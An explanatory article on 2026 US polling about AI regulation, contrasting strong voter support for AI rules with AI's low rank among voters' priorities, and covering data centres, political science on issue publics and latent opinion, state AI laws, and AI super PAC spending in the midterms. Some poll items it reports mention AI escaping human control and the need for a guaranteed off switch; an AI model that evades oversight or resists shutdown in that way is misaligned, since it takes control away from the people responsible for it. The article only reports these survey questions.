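# Why AI regulation is popular with voters but rarely a priority for them

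## What do polls show about support for AI rules and about AI's rank among voters' concerns?

Most Americans favour rules for artificial intelligence (AI) companies when pollsters describe them, and on many such rules Republicans and Democrats differ by only a few points. The rules range from compulsory safety measures for the most advanced systems to limits on exporting AI software and hardware. But few Americans mention AI when pollsters ask them to name the country's main problem or the issue that will decide their vote. This pattern held in 2026 up to the midterm elections on 3 November.

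*Support* is the share of people who say they favour a policy when a pollster describes it to them. *Salience* is how much an issue matters to a person compared with other issues, especially when deciding how to vote. A policy can have high support and low salience. For example, nine in ten residents of a town may say yes when a pollster asks whether the park needs more benches, but hardly any of them would choose a mayor based on benches.

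Pollsters usually measure support by asking about one policy on its own, often without mentioning trade-offs. Salience questions are supposed to make respondents weigh issues against each other, but pollsters vary considerably in how strictly they force that choice, and AI's score varies as a result.

### Support for AI rules

The most detailed recent figures come from the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that argues for government oversight of advanced AI. Its report *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) covers a survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026, with a margin of error of 4.2 points. The survey asked voters to choose between pairs of policies. One policy would legally require companies to put safety and security measures in place for their most advanced models, to prevent AI from making bioweapons or escaping human control. Voters preferred this requirement to no regulation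 by 78% to 8%, and to a ban on systems more powerful than today's by 66% to 21%. Between these two extremes, they preferred a temporary ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%.

The wording raised support for regulation, because anyone who picked "no regulation" had to accept that all responsibility would rest with the users of AI. More people chose the alternative when it was milder. Voters preferred required to voluntary review by 65% to 22%, and government-led to company-led standards by 62% to 24%. Across eight wordings of a question about federal oversight, support ranged from 78% to 59%, the lowest figure being for national-security testing of the most capable models. The institute also asked twice about banning a local data centre, changing only the alternative, and support for the ban fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative included safeguards. These results don't give a single level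 of support for AI regulation, but three-fifths to four-fifths is a fair description.

Support was higher when the institute asked people to agree or disagree with a statement. Some 86% agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch, 84% that Congress should make sure someone deals with the risk of losing control of AI, and 82% that companies should not build smarter-than-human AI until they can show they can control it. Survey researchers are cautious about this format because some people will agree with almost any statement. Democrats and Republicans differed by only two to six points on the main safety items. The widest gap was on export controls, which 72% of Republicans and 61% of Democrats favoured. Half of voters would let states regulate AI until Congress does, another 20% would let states keep their own rules indefinitely, and 16% would bar states from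 regulating it.

Pollsters that don't campaign on AI report majorities just as large. A Democratic and a Republican firm jointly run Fox News's polls. Their survey of 1,002 registered voters on 15–18 May 2026, reported in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026), found that 40% considered it "extremely" urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation and another 37% considered it "very" urgent. When asked what regulation should put first, 80% chose protecting the public interest and 19% chose promoting innovation. Answers differed more by age than by party. Protecting the public interest was the choice of 66% of voters under 30 and 88% of those aged 65 and over, compared with 77% of Republicans and 83% of Democrats.

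People can find AI regulation urgent without having a settled view of what it should consist of. When Fox News asked who should be responsible for it, voters agreed less. 54% gave a great deal of responsibility to the technology industry, 51% to the federal government, and 39% to the states. Voters also split 51% to 49% on whether the United States should coordinate with other countries or act alone.

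The highest figure of the autumn comes from Quinnipiac University, which polled 1,202 adults on 24–27 September. According to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026), 91% considered AI guardrails important. "Guardrails" are easy to support because the word doesn't commit anyone to a particular agency, penalty or law, so this is probably the highest support a poll could find.

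#### When the question includes a cost

Opponents of regulation say that rules would slow American companies and benefit China. Three pollsters have included such drawbacks in their questions. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% of respondents backed independent safety standards "even if they slowed development", a margin nearly as wide as the one for guardrails in general, according to EconoTimes.

Change Research, a polling firm that works mostly for Democratic and progressive clients, surveyed 2,702 registered voters on 3–7 April 2026. A majority preferred stricter AI rules even if the United States might lose its lead in AI to China, writes Swartz (2026) in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, without giving the size of that majority. The firm had found much the same in March 2025, when it asked 2,299 voters about stricter rules that would make American companies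 less competitive. Most voters in the 2025 survey also wanted to keep America's lead and slow China's progress. Party made more difference to the answers than in the AI Policy Institute's survey. Swartz describes a clear partisan difference, with Republicans more opposed to regulation, although more Republicans favoured it than opposed it even when the question mentioned China.

Lower company profits are a third possible cost. *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis*, a slide deck from the Democratic polling firm Blue Rose Research, reports a March 2026 survey of 6,594 people. In it, 58% wanted the government to prioritize helping workers displaced by AI, even if that limited what technology companies could earn. Another 20% preferred incentives for companies to keep innovating and outcompete the rest of the world, and 22% were unsure. The question was more about jobs and benefits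 than safety rules, so the lower figure does not prove that support shrinks as the cost becomes more concrete.

Voters therefore still support AI rules when pollsters mention a downside, at least for the kinds they have tried. But all three downsides affect developers, the nation's standing or shareholders rather than voters directly. In these questions, pollsters didn't ask voters whether they would pay more for a service or give one up.

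### AI's rank among voters' concerns

The Fox News question on urgency covers only AI, and a voter may call any number of issues extremely urgent, so the answers don't show how AI ranks among voters' concerns. To measure that, a pollster has to have voters weigh AI against other issues.

Gallup has done this for decades with an open-ended question: "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" There is no list to choose from. Interviewers record the answer and Gallup sorts it into a category afterwards. In Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, the running table of results, the category nearest to AI is "Advancement of computers/technology". It stood at 1% in September 2026, and in four of the six months before that it did not reach even 1%. The government and poor leadership came first with 30%, followed by the cost of living with 13%, the economy in general with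 11% and immigration with 10%. (Respondents may name more than one problem, which is why the column adds up to 133%.)

One per cent may be an undercount, because Gallup would count some worries about AI under the economy. A respondent who fears losing work to a machine might answer "jobs", and one whose electricity bill has risen because of a new data centre might answer "prices". But few respondents can have answered "jobs" because of AI, since the whole unemployment category also drew 1% that September.

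The political scientist Christopher Wlezien made a more basic objection in a 2005 article in *Electoral Studies*, arguing that the phrase "most important problem" mixes how important an issue is with how badly things are going. Many people who care a great deal about national defence would never call it a problem in a quiet year. If war breaks out, mentions of defence will jump, even though these people may care about it no more than before. The objection has some force for AI, because a voter could regard controlling it as very important and still not name it if they haven't yet seen anything go wrong. A low score on this question is therefore good evidence that people do not regard AI as a leading current problem, but weaker evidence that they regard it as unimportant.

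Other pollsters ask questions that avoid one or the other difficulty, and AI has done little better. Echelon Insights, a firm with Republican roots, shows respondents a list of 16 issues and asks which is the biggest facing the country. AI is listed separately, so answers about it aren't counted under another category. In Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), 1% chose AI first and 3% second, compared with 29% and 17% for the cost of living. Navigator Research's *Navigating the Battlefield Toplines* (2026), from a progressive polling project, covers 1,500 likely voters in closely contested congressional districts on 5–14 May. When asked which issue Congress should make its top priority, 1% chose AI. In Fox News's poll, which began the day after Navigator's ended, 77% of respondents called AI regulation extremely or very urgent.

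In July, Pew Research Center (2026) avoided the word "problem" and asked registered voters to name, in their own words, the one issue they would most like to hear their local candidates for Congress talk about. Of those voters, 29% named economic matters, including 15% who named the cost of living, and 9% named government ethics and reform. Pew listed every answer that reached 4%, and AI was not among them. Wlezien's objection applies less here, since a person might well want to hear a candidate discuss something important that has not yet gone wrong, but few voters named AI even so.

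Slightly more voters choose AI when they can name two top issues instead of one. *The Argument*, a liberal magazine that runs its own polls, surveyed 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026, and 6% listed AI as one of their top two issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). In April, only 6% of the senior Capitol Hill staff who answered Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) expected AI or data centres to be among voters' three most important issues.

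AI looks far more prominent when voters can choose as many issues as they like. The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC surveyed 1,119 adults for their AP-NORC poll on 8–12 October. EconoTimes reports that 85% counted the economy among the issues most important to their vote, compared with 84% for the cost of living, 69% for health care, 64% for the war with Iran and 35% for AI. Those five shares add up to 337%, so the average respondent chose more than three issues. The 35% who chose AI were therefore including it in a fairly long list of issues that matter to them.

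The following table sets three issues side by side under four kinds of question.

| What respondents had to do | Pollster and date | AI | Health care | Cost of living |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the country's main problem in their own words | Gallup, September 2026 | 1% (computers/technology) | 3% | 13% |
| Choose the single biggest issue from a list | Echelon Insights, June 2026 | 1% | 4% | 29% |
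| Choose the two biggest issues from a list | Echelon Insights, June 2026 | 4% | 13% | 46% |
| Say which issues are among the most important to their vote | AP-NORC, October 2026, in EconoTimes | 35% | 69% | 84% |

Every issue's percentage rises as the question becomes more permissive. Health care goes from 3% in September to 69% in October, too large a jump to reflect a real change in concern over so short a time. AI's rise from 1% to 35% also reflects the change in question, so it isn't evidence of a trend. In every row, AI ranks below health care, and health care ranks below the cost of living.

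#### The midterm lists

Gallup and Pew also asked voters in October to rate a set of issues one at a time. Saad (2026), in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, reports that the economy, health care and the Iran war led Gallup's results. Among the Gallup items covered in the press, the closest to AI was the construction of data centres. EconoTimes reports that 30% rated it "extremely important", against 47% for the situation in Iran. The 30% figure reflects concern about buildings, power and land at least as much as concern about the technology, so it cannot be used as a rating of AI.

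Pew's survey of 28 September to 4 October included 3,917 registered voters. In *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged*, Kiley, Shepard and colleagues (2026) report that 84% called the economy very important to their vote. Majorities said the same of the future of democracy (73%), health care (68%), education (62%), immigration (59%) and foreign policy (57%). AI is not among the issues for which the overview reports a majority.

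A single adverb can greatly change how many voters rate an issue as important. In figures that *Key Issues Shaping American Voters’ Choices* (Khatib, 2026) published three days before the election, half of registered voters called the economy "extremely important", and half said the same of health care. Pew's milder "very important" drew 84% for the economy and 68% for health care in the same season. Khatib's article mistakenly applies "extremely" to Pew's 84% as well. That mistake is easy to make, and it is a good reason to check the wording before comparing AI's rating in one poll with another issue's rating in a different one.

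On the eve of the US midterm elections, Reuters and Ipsos asked which issue mattered most in deciding how to vote. Among registered voters, 48% said the cost of living, 26% democratic norms and 13% immigration, which left 13% for all other issues, including AI (Lange, 2026, *Nine things on US voters' minds ahead of midterm elections*).

### Movement over time

The gap between support for AI rules and their priority among voters predates the 2026 campaign. In late October 2023, about a year after the release of ChatGPT, the polling firm Morning Consult asked 2,203 adults about 15 priorities. Regulating the use of AI came 11th, according to Axios' *AI regulation is not a priority for Americans* (2023). It was a top priority for 27% and an "important, but a lower priority" for 33%. Yet 78% in the same survey said that political advertisements made with AI should have to disclose it.

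By early 2026 AI was becoming more important to voters, but it remained a low priority. The Blue Rose Research deck, whose latest polls date from March 2026, reports that AI had risen in importance more than any other issue over the previous year but still ranked 29th of 39.

The rankings of 11th of 15 and 29th of 39 can't be treated as a trend, because the lists differ in length and content, and the 2023 survey asked about regulating AI while the later ranking concerns AI as an issue. Nor can the 27% who called AI regulation a top priority in 2023 be compared directly with the 35% who told AP-NORC in 2026 that AI was among the most important issues for their vote. Gallup's open-ended question keeps the same wording each month, and its technology category never exceeded 1% between March and September 2026. With numbers that small, ordinary sampling error would hide a modest rise. The evidence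 that AI is becoming more important to voters therefore comes mainly from Blue Rose Research's own ranking.

### Fear without priority

*The Argument*'s poll suggests that even the voters most afraid of AI rarely rank it among their top issues. In the poll, 27% of registered voters said AI was likely to cause human extinction. Jain reports that 25% of all voters held this belief but did not place AI among their top two issues.

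By subtraction, about 2% of voters both expected extinction and ranked AI in their top two, or roughly one in fourteen of those who thought extinction likely. About 4% of all voters ranked AI in their top two without expecting extinction, or roughly one in eighteen of the other 73%. These fractions are rough because the published percentages are whole numbers, but the two groups look similar. Believing that AI will probably end humanity seems to make a voter only slightly more likely, if at all, to put AI ahead of everyday concerns.

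The poll's headline says that these voters "don't care", which overstates the results. A respondent who can pick only two issues may choose the cost of living and health care and still be frightened of AI. It is also uncertain how firmly people hold a belief about extinction that they express when a pollster raises the subject.

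## Why does an issue with so much support rank so low?

If even people who expect AI to end humanity seldom rank it above everyday concerns, a lack of worry can't be the only reason it ranks low. Five common explanations are that other issues crowd AI out, its harms seem distant, pollsters count worry about it under other headings, the parties haven't taken clear sides, and many people have hardly thought about the rules they say they favour. Several of these could be true at once. Data centres, the large buildings that house the computers AI runs on, offer a partial test of these explanations because their effects are local and easy to see.

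### Competition from other issues

A voter who can name only one or two issues has to leave out nearly everything else they care about. Alec Tyson, lead pollster at Ipsos Public Affairs, gave roughly this explanation to The Verge in April 2026. More than 60% of both Republicans and Democrats in an Ipsos poll agreed that the government should regulate AI and that AI development should slow down. But Tyson said AI and data centres weren't "rising to the top of the list" when people said what was on their minds, and he compared attention to a limited supply of oxygen.

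Competition from prices, health care and the war with Iran had not weakened by the autumn. Khatib cites official figures showing that gasoline prices rose 9.1% in September and that energy prices were 20.4% higher than a year earlier.

Pew's July survey, in which AI fell short of the 4% needed to be listed, fits Tyson's account. The full results put "Tech/AI" at 2% of all adults, the same as crime (Pew Research Center, 2026). Education got only 1%, although most voters told Pew in the autumn that it was very important to their vote. So a tiny share on this kind of question is normal for an issue that people care about.

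However, 27% of adults in the July survey named no issue at all, so they could have named AI without dropping another issue. Monthly figures from Gallup (2026) give a rough test of what happens when rival issues fade. The share of Americans who named an economic problem as the country's most important fell from 37% in May to 28% in July. Over the same two months, immigration rose from 8% to 12%, while the technology category stayed below half a percent, as it had been in January and February, before mentions of war in the Middle East jumped. Competition explains why most issues can't rank near the top, but not why AI ranks below so many of them.

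### Distance from everyday life

AI may rank low because people expect it to harm the country more than themselves, or to harm them later rather than now. In its March 2026 survey, Blue Rose Research found that 79% of respondents were concerned that the government had no plan to protect workers from AI job losses, while 56% were concerned that they or a family member would lose a job to AI in the next year.

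Much of the 23-point gap may come from the questions' different time frames, rather than from people worrying more about society than about themselves. The question about family members had a one-year limit, while the question about the government had none. When the firm asked about AI driving down wages "for people like you", again with no time limit, 72% were concerned, close to the 77% who worried about entire industries disappearing.

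A July survey of 1,000 registered voters by Third Way, a centre-left think tank, offers a cleaner comparison. *Proceed with Caution* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that 74% of people who don't use AI expected it to affect society negatively, and 67% expected it to affect them personally in a negative way. Among occasional users, the figures were 51% and 44%. In both groups, people worried more for society than for themselves, but the difference was only about seven points.

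The 56% in the Blue Rose survey may also be too high. Only 52% were concerned about a job loss in the family in the next year from any cause, which should include AI, so mentioning AI probably prompted some of the concern. On a narrower question, *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% of workers worried that technology could make their own jobs obsolete, up seven points in a year. Yet still only 1% named technology as the country's most important problem that September, so personal worry can grow quickly without changing what people see as the country's main problem.

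The kinds of harm that people rank highly are better evidence that AI regulation ranks low because its harms seem distant. Jain argued that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see it in their own lives. In the same poll, voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries, but not in software engineering or manufacturing, the two already most exposed to AI. In Third Way's survey, the top concern was children and teenagers becoming victims of online predators, ahead of the rising cost of living. Online scams against older people came just behind the cost of living, while the pace of AI development was in the bottom half. The survey shows that a harm involving technology can outrank prices when people can picture it happening to a relative, but its list had many technology items, so it can't show where these concerns would come in a general ranking.

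### Worry recorded under other headings

The rankings may also understate concern about AI because pollsters record some of it as concern about jobs or prices. Blue Rose Research goes further, writing that voters see AI and the cost of living as "one unified threat". The firm infers this connection from separate answers about prices, fairness and AI. Its slides don't include a question asking whether people connect the two.

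Pew's July figures limit how large the undercount can be. Only 1% of adults named jobs, so AI would rise from 2% to 3% even if all of them were thinking of AI. Another 14% named the cost of living, and about half of them would also need to have been thinking of AI for it to reach 10%. That seems unlikely in a year when gasoline and grocery prices were more obvious reasons to complain.

A list of issues can also hide concern about AI. Pew Research Center gave the other half of its sample the same question with five issues to choose from, and AI wasn't one of them. In this version, 47% of respondents chose the economy, compared with 27% for all economic answers to the open-ended version. Respondents could also choose "other" and type an answer, but only 8% did, and Pew doesn't list AI separately among the answers it reports. Anyone who would otherwise have said AI probably chose something on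 the list.

Pollsters could measure the undercount fairly cheaply. They could reread the original answers to open-ended questions and count every mention of AI, automation or data centres, whatever category each answer went into. That would still miss people who were thinking of AI but said only "jobs". To find them, interviewers could ask everyone who names jobs or prices what is mainly to blame, without suggesting AI.

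An experiment could test whether ordinary rankings hide some concern about AI. Half the sample would see "artificial intelligence" on a list of issues, and the other half would see "job losses caused by AI" and "electricity bills raised by data centres" instead. If far more people chose the two specific items than the general one, and fewer chose jobs and the cost of living as a result, that would show that the rankings do hide some concern. Part of any increase might come from the wording, though, since the specific items would suggest a connection to AI that some respondents hadn't made.

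### Missing party cues

A *party cue* is a signal from a party or its leaders that shows supporters where their side stands on an issue. Without one, voters have less reason to connect the issue with their choice of candidate. Party cues on AI seem weak. *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026) reports that 22% of adults agreed with the Democrats on AI policy, 23% with the Republicans and 51% with neither. On each of the 11 other policies in the survey, between 21% and 33% agreed with neither party.

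A New York Times/Siena poll in September found a similar balance between the parties, with Republicans holding a small lead on which party voters trusted more to handle AI (Rothschild, 2026, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*). This is compatible with Pew's result, because asking which party people trust more invites them to choose a side, whereas Pew offered "neither" as an answer. The narrow lead doesn't mean that voters had come to see AI as a Republican issue.

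But clear party positions don't seem to be enough to make an issue a priority. In its July survey, Pew asked people about their agreement with the parties and the one issue they most wanted to hear candidates discuss, so the two sets of answers can be compared.

| Issue | Agree with neither party on it | Most want candidates to talk about it |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 51% | 2% |
| Health care | 28% | 4% |
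| Economy | 25% | 27% |
| Crime | 25% | 2% |
| Education | 25% | 1% |
| Environment | 24% | 1% |
| Immigration | 21% | 7% |

The lack of clear party positions on AI may keep it from deciding votes, but it is a poor explanation for why so few people mention it. About three-quarters of adults sided with one party or the other on the environment, and Democrats had a 14-point advantage, yet only 1% named it as the issue they most wanted to hear about. Crime and education show a similar pattern. Low voter interest could also be the cause of unclear party positions, because parties have little reason to take a clear position on something that few voters ask about.

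### Weakly held views

People can agree with a proposal in a survey without having thought about it before, and they may not think about it again. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, found signs of this in April 2023, when it polled 2,444 American adults. Some 70% favoured a federal agency to regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, and 21% were opposed. But 72% worried little or not at all about AI in their daily lives, and fewer than 10% worried a lot. The organisation said more work was needed to check that its questions measured real attitudes rather than "pseudo-opinions".

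Its comparison with another poll gives some grounds for that caution. Three months earlier, Monmouth University had asked a very similar question about an FDA-like agency, and only 55% were in favour, with 41% opposed. The two polls differed even more on whether AI would do more good than harm, with 9% saying it would in Monmouth's poll and 48% in the later one. Monmouth had described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", and the answer options also differed. People with firm opinions would probably have been less affected by such changes.

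Newer polling also found that optimism about AI varied with the wording of the question, while pessimism hardly changed. In January 2026, Blue Rose Research found that 18% were optimistic about AI's long-term impact on society, 39% were pessimistic and 29% weren't sure. When it asked about the future development of AI, 44% were optimistic and 41% pessimistic. Part of the difference could be genuine, since some people may have expected the technology to improve without expecting society to benefit.

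Support for regulation itself looks firmer than this. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply* (2026) reports that 68% of adult citizens said in both the spring and summer that the government had done "too little" to regulate AI. In Third Way's poll, only 3% of daily AI users and 6% of non-users said that AI needed no regulation, although the two groups had almost opposite views of the technology. Pseudo-opinions could still produce steady totals if individual changes of mind cancelled out, and only a survey that re-interviewed the same people could rule that out.

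How strongly voters support AI regulation depends on the rule. Whittaker reports that 84% supported safety standards for the most powerful AI models, including 58% who supported them strongly. Protection for victims of scams, deepfakes and other harmful AI-generated content had 89% support, including 74% who supported it strongly. Total support differed by only five points, but strong support differed by 16. Many voters feel strongly about safety standards for advanced AI, but more feel strongly about rules against harms that affect people more directly.

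### Data centres as a contrasting case

Data centres need land, water and a lot of electricity, and people living nearby can see them being built. In March 2026, 71% of Americans opposed building an AI data centre in their area, and 48% were strongly opposed, according to Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, published in May. Only 53% opposed a local nuclear power plant in the same survey, and opposition to nuclear plants has not exceeded 63% since Gallup began asking about them in 2001.

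Opposition to data centres also grew quickly, from 49% in the spring to 61% in June and July, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center. Gallup found 71% opposed at about the same time as Annenberg's spring survey, so the levels in different polls aren't comparable, but Annenberg's rise comes from its own repeated surveys.

In October, 30% of voters told Gallup that data-centre construction was extremely important to their vote, a large share for an issue about one type of building. But data centres were in the bottom half of the concerns that Third Way tested, even though 65% of voters supported pausing construction until there were AI regulations. NewsRadio 1040 WHO's *Survey* (2026), an Iowa station's report on polling in five battleground states, likewise describes data centres as not a major priority for voters.

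The explanation that fits best is that AI feels distant to voters. In WNYC's *Data centers are a political issue crossing party lines*, Amanda Litman, whose organisation Run for Something works with Democratic candidates for state and local office, called data centres the most tangible form of the threat people see in AI. An October CNBC poll shows how much location matters. According to Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026), nearly 55% of supporters of President Trump's MAGA movement wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress worked on regulations, and 27% favoured a pause. But only 29% would support a data centre within ten miles of their home, and 40% would oppose one.

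The same case weakens the argument about party cues, because voters turned against data centres before the parties gave them a clear lead. Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026) describes how grassroots pressure broke a bipartisan consensus in favour of building, with candidates in both parties hurrying to distance themselves from projects their own leaders had courted. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that in Ohio, the Democratic Senate candidate Sherrod Brown ran an advertisement calling the Republican incumbent, Jon Husted, the "face of data centers". Competition from other issues still seems to matter, since even a visible local harm ranked below prices and health care.

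Some concern about data centres belongs under other issues, such as the environment or the economy. When Gallup asked opponents for their reasons, half mentioned the use of resources such as water and energy, and about a fifth mentioned economic costs such as higher utility bills. After environmental, economic and quality-of-life reasons, most of the remaining opposition came from concerns about AI itself. Opposition to data centres is therefore an imperfect measure of concern about AI. In Annenberg's surveys, opposition to building them locally rose between spring and summer without a matching rise in demand for AI regulation.

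## How much does a large but low-priority majority matter in politics?

Politicians sometimes follow voters on an issue that voters rank well below prices and health care, as they have on data centres. Political scientists disagree about how common this is. Some argue that a majority focused on other issues usually loses to a smaller group that cares more. Others argue that politicians worry even about an inattentive majority, because an opponent could always draw its attention to what they have done.

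### Why a majority can lose

Most people care strongly about only a few issues. The psychologist Jon Krosnick (1990) argued in *Government Policy and Citizen Passion* that the electorate therefore contains many *issue publics*, each a minority of people who care enough about one issue to follow it and act or vote on it. Members of an issue public have firmer opinions on their issue and give it more weight when choosing a candidate. Other people may have an opinion on the issue, but it has little effect on their vote. If Krosnick is right, a politician should pay more attention to how many people on each side would base their vote on an AI rule than to how many support it.

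A hypothetical example shows how a minority can win. A candidate must decide whether to back a rule in a district of 100,000 voters, where 80,000 favour the rule, 10,000 oppose it and 10,000 have no opinion. If 1% of supporters and 10% of opponents choose a candidate based on this issue, backing the rule gains 800 votes and loses 1,000. If the share of supporters rises above 1.25%, backing the rule gains more votes than it loses, and at 2% it gains 1,600. A rise from 1% to 2% could therefore reverse the candidate's decision, yet an ordinary poll of 1,000 people would be unlikely to detect it.

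The example assumes that the rival candidate takes the opposite position. If both candidates back the rule, supporters and opponents have no reason to choose between them on that issue.

*The Tyranny of the Single-Minded* (Laurent Bouton, Paola Conconi and colleagues, 2021) compared the votes of US senators at different distances from their next election. This is possible because senators serve six-year terms and a third of them face election every two years. The paper found that as re-election approached, Democrats voted more often with gun-rights supporters and Republicans voted more often with environmentalists. Retiring senators showed no such change. Elections also made no difference to votes on abortion, which the researchers attributed to single-issue voters on both sides.

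AI has no obvious equivalent of the gun owner who will vote against any politician who supports gun control. The most determined opponents of AI regulation are companies and investors, who have few votes but plenty of money and technical knowledge. *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), by the political scientist Pepper Culpepper, shows how such groups get their way, using the rules on hostile takeovers in France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands. Thousands of people can lose their jobs in a takeover, but voters rarely take an interest in the rules. Culpepper found that company managers usually got the rules they wanted, mainly because they lobbied well and legislators deferred to their expertise. Managers had less control over executive pay, an issue that angered the public.

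#### How often majorities get their way

Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips (2012) compared public opinion with state law in *The Democratic Deficit in the States*. They studied 39 policies in eight areas, including abortion, education, health care and law enforcement. National polls include too few people in small states to measure opinion there directly, so they used a statistical model to estimate how demographic groups in each state would answer, then weighted the groups by their share of the state's population.

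States were more likely to have a policy when more of their residents supported it, but policy matched the majority's view only about half the time. Both findings can be true if states tend to act only when support is well above 50%. Policy matched the majority's view more often on salient issues and in states with more professional legislatures.

These results suggest that AI's low priority makes majority opinion less likely to become law, but they are hard to apply to AI. Lax and Phillips measured salience by newspaper coverage, not by asking voters to rank issues. AI gets a lot of coverage but ranks low with voters, so its salience could be high or low depending on the measure.

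### Why politicians may act anyway

A politician who ignores an inattentive majority runs the risk that it will start paying attention. In *The Logic of Congressional Action* (1990), the political scientist R. Douglas Arnold argued that members of Congress try to avoid this risk. Before a vote, they consider the opinions people might form if someone later told them about the vote. This is *latent opinion*, a view that voters are not acting on now but could if an opponent or an event drew attention to the issue.

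Arnold also explained that latent opinion is most dangerous to a politician when voters notice an effect, connect it to something the government did, and can identify their own representative's part in it. This is easier after a recorded vote on a simple question than when the measure is a clause deep inside a long bill. Legislators who want to do something unpopular therefore have good reason to avoid a separate vote on it.

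A second objection is that the issues people call important in polls may not be the ones that decide their votes. Thomas Leeper and Joshua Robison (2020), in *More Important, but for What Exactly?*, found little evidence that voters give more weight to an issue because they call it important. If they are right, AI's low ranking is weak evidence that the issue cannot affect elections. By the same reasoning, though, a voter who tells a pollster that AI was a major factor might have chosen the same candidate without it.

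### Laws on AI in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a huge budget bill by 215 votes to 214. One clause would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who voted for the bill, said afterwards that she hadn't known about the clause and would have voted no if she had. Seventeen Republican governors objected to the clause, as did 40 state attorneys general from both parties. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it.

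Arnold's theory fits this sequence well, because the moratorium survived while it was obscure and failed once senators had to vote on it separately. But the vote margin exaggerates the opposition. A compromise on a shorter moratorium had just collapsed, and even Ted Cruz, the moratorium's leading supporter in the Senate, voted to remove it. Fear of voters was also not the only pressure on senators, since state officials had their own powers to protect.

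President Trump tried to restrict state AI laws without Congress. His executive order of 11 December 2025 told the Justice Department to challenge them in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband funding from states. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* described the order as a challenge to voters in both Democratic and Republican states. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law. Leicht, in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, compared the order to a cheque that supporters of faster AI development still had to cash. The White House used a March 2026 policy framework to ask for a federal law overriding state rules, according to CFR's *The Coming AI Backlash*, but Congress had not passed one by the midterms.

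California and New York kept their laws on the most advanced AI systems. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Industry still influenced what these laws require. California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024 after many technology companies opposed it. Hochul signed the RAISE Act only after legislators agreed to changes, including a cut in the maximum fine from $30 million to $3 million. Culpepper's argument fits these details better than it fits the laws' passage, since few voters would notice the size of a fine.

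Few of the senior congressional staff Punchbowl News surveyed in the spring expected AI to be a top issue for voters. That prediction doesn't show whether they thought AI mattered to their own party's chances. By the autumn, many campaigns were acting as if AI mattered to their chances.

### Money in the midterms

A *super PAC* is a US campaign group that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate that spending with candidates. Companies and investors can use one to threaten politicians even when few voters share the donors' priorities. In 2026 super PACs campaigned on both sides of AI regulation.

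Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Its biggest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Public First, which has significant backing from the AI company Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. Each network has one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans. Two newer groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, mostly try to defeat candidates they see as friendly to the AI industry.

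Stan cites a tracker that found $79 million in total spending across 68 House and Senate seats. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, uses a different tracker that found $72.3 million, of which the industry side spent $27.9 million and groups favouring stronger rules spent $44.4 million. By the second count, those groups outspent the industry side, so their successes don't show public opinion defeating a richer opponent.

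Most of the money went into primaries. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that the two main networks spent $50.7 million on them, including $21.3 million on one candidate, Alex Bores. Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, ran for a safe Democratic seat in New York City. According to Stan, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. He lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future, the industry network, could claim to have stopped a prominent opponent, but it did not get a candidate who opposed regulation.

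Both networks then spent far less on the general election. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to Sledge. Campaign-finance observers told Sledge that the networks had realized how unpopular AI had become.

Another possible reason is that backing safe candidates produces an impressive record. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) describes this strategy in the cryptocurrency industry. The industry's main super PAC won all 74 races where it backed the favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Win rates are therefore a poor measure of a super PAC's influence unless they leave out safe seats.

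The table shows the main general-election results that Gage lists, leaving out most of Leading the Future's safe seats.

| Group | Candidates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Backed Republicans Darline Graham (South Carolina, Senate), Aaron Flint (Montana) and Laurie Buckhout (North Carolina) | All three lost |
| Leading the Future | Backed Democrat Jared Moskowitz (Florida) | Won |
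| Public First | Backed Democrats Manny Rutinel (Colorado), Brian Poindexter (Ohio), Bob Brooks (Pennsylvania) and Scott Wiener (California) | All four won |
| Public First | Backed Republicans Carlos De La Cruz and Alex Mealer (Texas), Rhett Marques (Alabama), Scott Singer (Florida) and Pete Ricketts (Nebraska, Senate) | Ricketts won, the other four lost |
| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | Opposed nine Republicans and one Democrat | All ten lost |

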